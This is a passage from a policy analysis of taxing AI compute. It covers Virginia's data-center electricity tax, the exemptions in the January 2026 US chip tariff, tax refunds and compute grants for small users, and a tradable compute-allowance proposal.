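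The only size threshold is in the definition of a data center, which requires equipment that handles at least one megawatt of power and cooling. A facility just below the threshold pays nothing, while one that uses a full megawatt all year pays about $96,000. That is tiny compared with the cost of building the data center, so few owners would redesign one to stay under the threshold.

Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment. The exemption costs the state about three times the maximum the electricity tax can raise, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026), which calls the compromise essentially what industry lobbyists asked for. But in E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says the deal, which costs the industry $1.2 billion over two years,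 will drive away investment.

Virginia's tax is much easier to collect than a tiered chip levy would be. If several companies share a data center, the utility adds the tax to the bill of whoever pays for the electricity. An operator that generates its own power reports its use to the state and pays directly. The state doesn't need to know how large each tenant is or who rents its chips, because the rate is the same for all.

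## Exemptions, refunds and compute grants for small users

A government could also charge a flat tax and help small users separately, by exempting their purchases, refunding the tax after they pay it, or spending part of the revenue on computing time for them. It would then have to check only the users it wants to help, whereas a tiered levy requires it to measure every large buyer. The table shows how each kind of relief would usually work.

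| | Exemption | Refund | Compute grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The importer or manufacturer, with proof from the buyer | The buyer, or the seller on the buyer's behalf | The research group |
| Who checks | Customs or the tax authority, often in a later audit | The tax authority, before it pays | A funding agency, before it makes the award |
| When the help arrives | At purchase | Weeks or months after purchase | Before purchase, but only for applicants who win |
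| Help for users who rent | Only if the cloud company can show who will use the chip | Possible, if the tax can be traced to each rented hour | Simple, because the grant can pay for rented hours |

### The January 2026 tariff

The US import duty of January 2026 shows how much depends on the wording of an exemption. Under the proclamation in the Federal Register, the 25 percent duty applies only to chips in one of two performance bands. Performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. One band runs from 14,000 to 17,500, for chips with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second. The other runs from 20,800 to 21,100, for chips with a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. The bands include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips, which exceed the upper limits.

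The proclamation exempts seven uses within the United States: data centers, research and development, startups, the public sector, repairs and replacements, consumer electronics, and civil industry. The commerce secretary can add others. These exemptions nominally cover almost every small user of compute, but the definitions in the annex favor large buyers in several ways.

A data center qualifies for the exemption only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so the exemption covers a hyperscaler's new campus but not a university's server room. Epoch AI estimates that a 100-megawatt data center costs about $3.8 billion.

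A university would have to claim the research exemption instead, or the public-sector one if it is a state university. The research exemption has no size limit. It covers systematic study and the use of knowledge to produce useful devices or services, including developing prototypes. OpenAI could argue that training a new model qualifies just as much as a graduate student's experiment.

The proclamation defines a startup as an "emerging growth company," a term from US securities law. The annual revenue of such a company must be below a limit, which is set at more than $1 billion, and some other conditions apply. A specialist cloud company with $2 billion in revenue and several 50-megawatt sites could be too large for the startup exemption and too small for the data-center exemption. To be exempt, it would have to show that its customers use the chips for research or another exempt purpose.

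The next table shows why exempting large data centers matters so much. It uses the same invented market as before, in which large buyers start with 90 percent of compute and have an elasticity of 0.5, small buyers have an elasticity of 1, and sellers pass on a 25 percent tax in full.

| Who is exempt | Large buyers' use | Small buyers' use | Large buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80.5 | 8 | 91.0% |
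| Everyone | 90 | 10 | 90.0% |
| Large buyers only | 90 | 8 | 91.8% |
| Small buyers only | 80.5 | 10 | 89.0% |

If only large buyers are exempt, concentration rises more than it would without exemptions. If everyone is exempt, small users keep their compute, but the tax has no effect on domestic AI development and raises no money from it. The January tariff comes close to exempting everyone. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* argues that the duty applies mainly to chips that pass through the United States on the way to other countries. American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff* estimates that a 25 percent semiconductor tariff with broad exemptions would raise costs by only $4 billion.

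Hsiao says the data-center exemption is why $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country in six months almost free of the duty. The narrow performance bands must also be part of the reason, because a Blackwell chip falls outside them and needs no exemption. Ending the exemption without widening the bands might therefore change less than one would expect from the import figures.

The exemption was still in place in late August. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, reports that the Commerce Department had not published the review, due on July 1, that would decide the exemption's future. If the president ended only this exemption, the tariff would become more like the one in the last row of the table, at least until large companies began to claim the research exemption.

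CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) predicts that applying the tariff to data centers would relocate, cancel or delay about 20 percent of the construction planned for 2026 to 2030. CCIA estimates that costs would rise by 15.6 percent, so its forecast implies an elasticity of about 1.5. If so, large buyers would be more sensitive to price than a research group with a fixed grant, and a flat tax would reduce concentration. But a data center that moves to Brazil still supplies compute to its owner, so CCIA's figure overstates how much compute large buyers would lose.

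The broader tariff under discussion would also add an exemption for chip makers that invest in the United States. The Korea Times describes Commerce Secretary Lutnick's version of this exemption, and Taiwan has already negotiated terms. According to Reason, Taiwanese companies that build American factories may import 2.5 times their planned US capacity duty-free during construction. UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reports that Taiwan has secured a rate of at most 15 percent on imports above its quota. This relief goes to the manufacturer, so it would lower the price for both Amazon and a university without favoring small users.

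### Claiming an exemption at the border

An importer claims an exemption from the January duty when the chips arrive. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Guidance* (2026) lists a separate tariff code for each exempt use, and an importer who enters the right code pays no duty. The guidance doesn't explain how to prove the use. The law firm Snell & Wilmer advises importers to keep good records, because customs may audit even those who have followed the rules.

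This system suits a company that imports 50,000 chips for its own campus, because it knows where they will go. A distributor that imports 100 servers to sell from stock may not know which ones a university will buy. It risks a penalty if it claims the research exemption for all 100, but if it pays the duty and includes it in the price, a university that qualifies for the exemption still pays more. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund of import duty that US law often allows when imported goods leave the country.

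### Tax relief for schools and scientific instruments

Congress has already exempted sales to some buyers from the federal taxes on manufacturers. Section 4221 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Certain tax-free sales*, lets manufacturers sell goods tax-free to state and local governments and nonprofit educational organizations for their exclusive use. The section defines educational organizations as schools with a regular faculty, a curriculum and enrolled students, so an independent nonprofit that tests AI models wouldn't qualify. If Congress copied this exemption into a chip tax to protect safety research, it would need a wider definition.

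The exclusive-use condition is also strict. A university that rented its idle chips to a startup at night could lose the exemption, even though the rental would give small users more compute.

The law is more flexible when goods reach a school through a middleman. A ruling published by the federal Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB) concerned a purchasing cooperative that bought taxable goods and resold them to its members, including nonprofit schools. The manufacturer owed tax on its sale to the cooperative because the cooperative wasn't a school, but it could claim back the tax on goods that schools bought for their exclusive use.

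A refund to the seller helps a university only if the seller passes it on. Under *26 U.S.C. § 6416*, a manufacturer seeking a refund generally has to show that it didn't include the tax in its price or that it has repaid the tax to the final buyer. Without such a condition, Nvidia could charge a university $37,500 for a chip, including $7,500 in tax, and keep the refund.

*Internal Revenue Code § 6416* lets the company that extends credit for certain fuel purchases claim the tax refund. That company has to register and show either that it didn't collect the tax from the buyer or that the buyer agreed to the claim in writing. If it never collects the tax, the buyer doesn't have to pay it up front or file a claim.

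Scientific instruments are a closer parallel to research chips. Nonprofit scientific and educational institutions can import them duty-free under heading 9810.00.60 of the US tariff schedule. The institution has to apply, and the Commerce Department checks that no American company makes an instrument of equivalent scientific value. For five years, the institution can't sell the instrument or use it commercially.

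Under Customs and Border Protection's guidance, goods subject to the January duty remain eligible for exemptions in that chapter of the tariff schedule, but a university would still have to persuade officials that an AI chip is a scientific instrument. A flat tax on both domestic and imported chips would not need the test of whether an equivalent is made in the United States. The five-year rule would be worth copying, because five years is most of an AI chip's working life.

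### Reaching users who rent

An exemption for chips sold to universities does not help a research group that rents chips, because the cloud company owns them. A startup, a bank and a university may all use the same chip in the same week, so relief for renters has to depend on hours of use.

If the tax adds 29 cents to each rented hour, as estimated earlier, a university group that rents 20,000 hours would be due a refund of about $5,800. The cloud company could take that amount off the group's bill and claim it from the government, much as the credit company does for fuel tax. The group wouldn't have to wait for a refund or deal with the tax authority.

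The cloud company would also need to account for chips it bought before the tax. If it paid tax on 40 percent of its chips and couldn't tell which ones ran the university's jobs, a fair average refund would be about 12 cents an hour. In a shortage, even 12 cents might be too much, because the cloud company may have absorbed the tax instead of raising its rents. With the refund, the university would then pay less than it did before the tax. A government that wants to support research may accept that, but it should count the money as a subsidy rather than compensation.

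Cloud companies also need to know who their customers are, and a new export rule will make some of them collect much of that information anyway. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule, which the Commerce Department released on November 16. The rule requires a license to supply covered chips to a data center that gives a company based in China, or owned by one, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 rates between 14,000 and 17,500 units, so the limit equals roughly 690 to 860 H200s.

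Under the export rule, sellers are expected to keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers, including customers that get access through an intermediary. A refund program could use similar records to find out who owns a customer. But ownership doesn't show whether a customer is small or does research, and the existing checks concern data centers abroad. Accreditation would be an easy test for universities, but startups and independent nonprofits would need a separate register.

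### Developers who publish their models

A legislator might prefer to exempt anyone who publishes the models they train, since outsiders can study published models without owning the chips that trained them. Nobody seems to be proposing such an exemption now, and it would be difficult to write.

Large companies also publish models, as Meta did when it released the parameters of its Llama models. If a company bought 100,000 chips and used 1 percent of its chip time to train a model that it published, exempting the whole company would save it $750 million in tax. Exempting only the chip time used to train that model would save it $7.5 million. An exemption capped at $1 million a year per developer would cover the tax on 133 chips, which is enough for most university groups but of little value to Meta.

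The tax is also due before anyone knows what the developer will publish. The government could refund the tax after publication, but a small group might wait a year or more for the money. The government would have to decide whether publishing the parameters is enough for a refund, or whether the developer must also release its code and training data under a license that lets others use them.

Publishing a model is a poor condition for a refund, particularly for safety research. A group that trains a deceptive model to study its behavior may have good reason to keep the model private, and would then lose the refund. Researchers who test other people's models publish papers instead of models, so they would get no refund.

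Grants would avoid these problems. Kevin O'Neil of the Rockefeller Foundation suggests, in a commentary reproduced in Kritik Bakış's *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025), that governments could spend AI tax revenue on projects including open-source models and safety research. An agency could fund open models it expects researchers to use and private experiments it expects to learn from.

### Nominal partners and company nonprofits

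Tax-free chips would give large companies a reason to buy through small users. The five-year resale rule covers a university that sells its chips, but a company could also use the chips without owning them. For example, a company could give a university $30 million for 1,000 chips and take 95 percent of the computing time. The purchase would avoid $7.5 million in tax, so the company could pay the university another $2 million and still save $5.5 million.

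An exclusive-use rule would stop this, but it would also deny relief to real collaborations between company scientists and students. Charging tax in proportion to outside use would be fairer. In this example, the university would owe 95 percent of the tax, or $7.125 million, and would keep relief only for the time its own researchers used. Shared clusters usually log who runs each job, so the university would already have most of the evidence needed to calculate each share.

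Nonprofit status is a weak safeguard because a nonprofit can be closely tied to a company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019. If nonprofits could buy chips tax-free with no limits on who uses them, a laboratory with that structure could buy through its nonprofit and run commercial work on the chips. A rule against any company funding would be too strict, because many independent researchers rely on free credits from AI companies. The government should ask who controls the nonprofit and who uses the chips.

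Each form of relief exposes the government to a different amount of loss. With an exemption, the government loses the tax at once and has to recover it if an audit finds abuse. With a refund, it can inspect a year of usage records before it pays. A grant limits the loss to the size of the award, and the agency awarding it can reject an applicant whose independence looks doubtful. But judging independence case by case also lets the agency favor applicants it likes, which is harder under a simple tax rule.

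### What the relief would cost

In the illustrative market, small users who get a full refund keep all 10 of their units, while large buyers cut back to 80.5. The government collects tax on all 90.5 units and refunds the tax on 10, so the refund costs about 11 percent of the gross tax (10 ÷ 90.5). Exempting small users instead would leave the government with the same net revenue. Either way, it would receive 9 percent less than from a flat tax with no relief.

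The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumption that small users hold 10 percent of compute. If they held 2 percent, a full refund would cost 2.2 percent of the gross tax. If companies falsely claimed 5 units of their own use as small users', the cost in the original example would rise by half.

In a shortage with fixed output, the refund would cost about 12 percent of the gross tax and leave small users with 20 percent more compute than before. The seller absorbs most of the tax, so a full refund gives small users much more than they lost.

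Hsiao's import data show that the United States imported $143.2 billion of processing units in six months. A 25 percent tax on all of them would have raised roughly $35.8 billion if nobody had bought fewer. Refunding a tenth of that would cost about $3.6 billion. A grant program that received 1 percent of the revenue would have $358 million, about ten times the five-year budget of the new center that runs the National AI Research Resource. Such a program could therefore be large by current standards and still cost far less than a refund for every small user, though it would have to choose whom to help.

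### A refund or a grant

Suppose a laboratory used to buy 100 units of compute at $1 each, and the tax raises the price to $1.25. It now needs another $25 to buy the same amount. A full refund gives it 25 cents for each unit it buys, while a grant gives it $25 however much it buys.

With either the refund or the grant, the laboratory can buy its original 100 units. If it finds a way to do the same research with 90, it saves $10 under the refund, because each unit costs $1 after the tax is returned. Under the grant it saves $12.50, because each unit costs the full taxed price of $1.25 and the laboratory keeps the whole $25 grant. The grant therefore makes up for the tax but still encourages the laboratory to economize, and if it does, it ends up better off than before the tax.

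The laboratory would save the same amount if the grant came as cloud credits, as long as it also spent some of its own money on compute. It could pay for the first units with credits and save its own cash. But if all its money were restricted to compute, it couldn't spend the savings on anything else, so it would have little reason to economize under either system.

A refund also arrives late. If the laboratory has only $100, it can buy just 80 units at first, and it pays $20 in tax. When the refund comes, it can buy 16 more units, and the refund on those pays for another 3.2. The total approaches 100:

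80 + 16 + 3.2 + 0.64 + … = 100

With quarterly refunds, the laboratory would reach 99.2 units after two refunds. If the refund came at the end of the year, a one-year project would have only 80 units, the same as with no refund. A discount on the bill would avoid this delay for renters, and an exemption would do the same for groups that buy their own chips.

Small users can't count on getting a grant. If a compute program funded 19 percent of applications, as NSF did in fiscal year 2025, about four in five applicants would pay the tax and receive no grant. Even if the program provided as much compute as small users lost in total, most of them could still have less than before the tax.

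A formula could spread the money more evenly. The government could pay every eligible laboratory 25 percent of what it spent on compute in a fixed year before the tax. Payments would arrive on time, and nobody would have to judge research proposals. But new laboratories would have no past spending to count. If the government updated the base year to include them, laboratories would learn that spending more on compute now means a larger payment later, and the grant would gradually become a delayed refund.

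Faivre and Cen list steady funding for AI oversight as a main reason to tax AI. Congress would have to reserve the revenue for grants to keep their funding steady, since it could otherwise spend the money elsewhere. Even a reserved share would fall if chip purchases fell. A tax exemption usually stays in force until Congress changes it, so researchers can plan around it more easily than around a yearly budget. An exemption with a five-year rule is probably the better protection for universities that buy chips, while a discount on the bill or a grant would be more useful to groups that rent compute or have no money for it.

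### Tradable compute allowances

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose limiting compute with tradable allowances instead of a tax. They argue that the race for scale has priced academics and smaller companies out of AI, and that rewarding efficiency would help both groups. Their system covers only inference, meaning the use of finished models, because they think a limit on training would damage research. It applies only to companies whose computation exceeds a set amount.

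The government would give each of these companies free allowances every year:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the amount of arithmetic the company performs. The benchmark is the power a reasonably efficient company would need per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government could raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish monopolistic behavior. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would face heavy penalties for exceeding their limit.

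If the benchmark is one allowance per unit of arithmetic, a small company that performs 10 units gets 10 allowances. If it needs 20 percent less power than the benchmark, it uses 8 allowances and can sell 2. Bornstein and Bedi expect such sales to give startups a new source of income.

But a large company that is equally efficient and performs 1,000 units could sell 200 allowances. The system rewards efficiency rather than small size, and large companies may well be more efficient because they can afford newer chips and better cooling. A university with old hardware would have to buy allowances from them if the rules covered it. If its use fell below the threshold, it would owe nothing but get no allowances to sell. The proposal doesn't resolve this conflict between exempting small users and paying them.

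Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company uses less compute under their system, given a simple model of its choices. Let x be the arithmetic it performs, a the cost of each unit, and k a number that describes how quickly extra compute improves its results. Without allowances, the company chooses x to maximize

−1 ÷ xᵏ − a × x

The first term is the loss from a weaker model, which shrinks as x grows. The best choice is x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1)). If allowances trade at a price b per unit of arithmetic, every unit the company performs also costs it b, either because it has to buy an allowance or because it can't sell one. The best choice becomes

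x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

This is smaller whenever b is above zero. If k is 1 and the allowance price is a quarter of the cost of compute, use falls by 10.6 percent, as it does for the large buyers in the illustrative market.

The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the formula, so the allowances work like a grant. They change how much money the company ends up with but not how much compute it uses. In this example, a company comes out ahead if its allowances cover more than about 94 percent of its former use. Two companies with the same k and the same costs also cut their compute use by the same percentage, whatever their size. The proof therefore shows only that total compute falls. Bornstein and Bedi argue that small users would gain a larger share, but they don't prove it.

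The proof also assumes a constant cost per operation, a fixed allowance price, and a number of free allowances that doesn't depend on the company's choices. The last assumption conflicts with the paper's allocation rule, which gives more allowances to companies that perform more arithmetic. If a company were exactly as efficient as the benchmark and its allowances matched its current output, it would receive enough free allowances to cover each extra operation. It would have no reason to perform less arithmetic, though it could still profit by using less power for each operation.

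Basing allowances on past output would weaken this effect but hurt growing companies. Bornstein and Bedi point to the European Union's carbon market, which uses a two-year average with adjustments. Without adjustments, a startup that performed 100 units one year and 200 the next would get allowances for 150. If it doubled its use again, to 400, it would have to buy allowances for the other 250, while a company that hadn't grown would get all it needed for free.

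A higher assistance factor for small users could offset some of this. With a factor of 1.5, the small company in the earlier example would get 15 allowances and could sell 7 instead of 2. But a large company could collect the extra allowances through a small partner, so the government would need the same checks on ownership and use as for a tax exemption.
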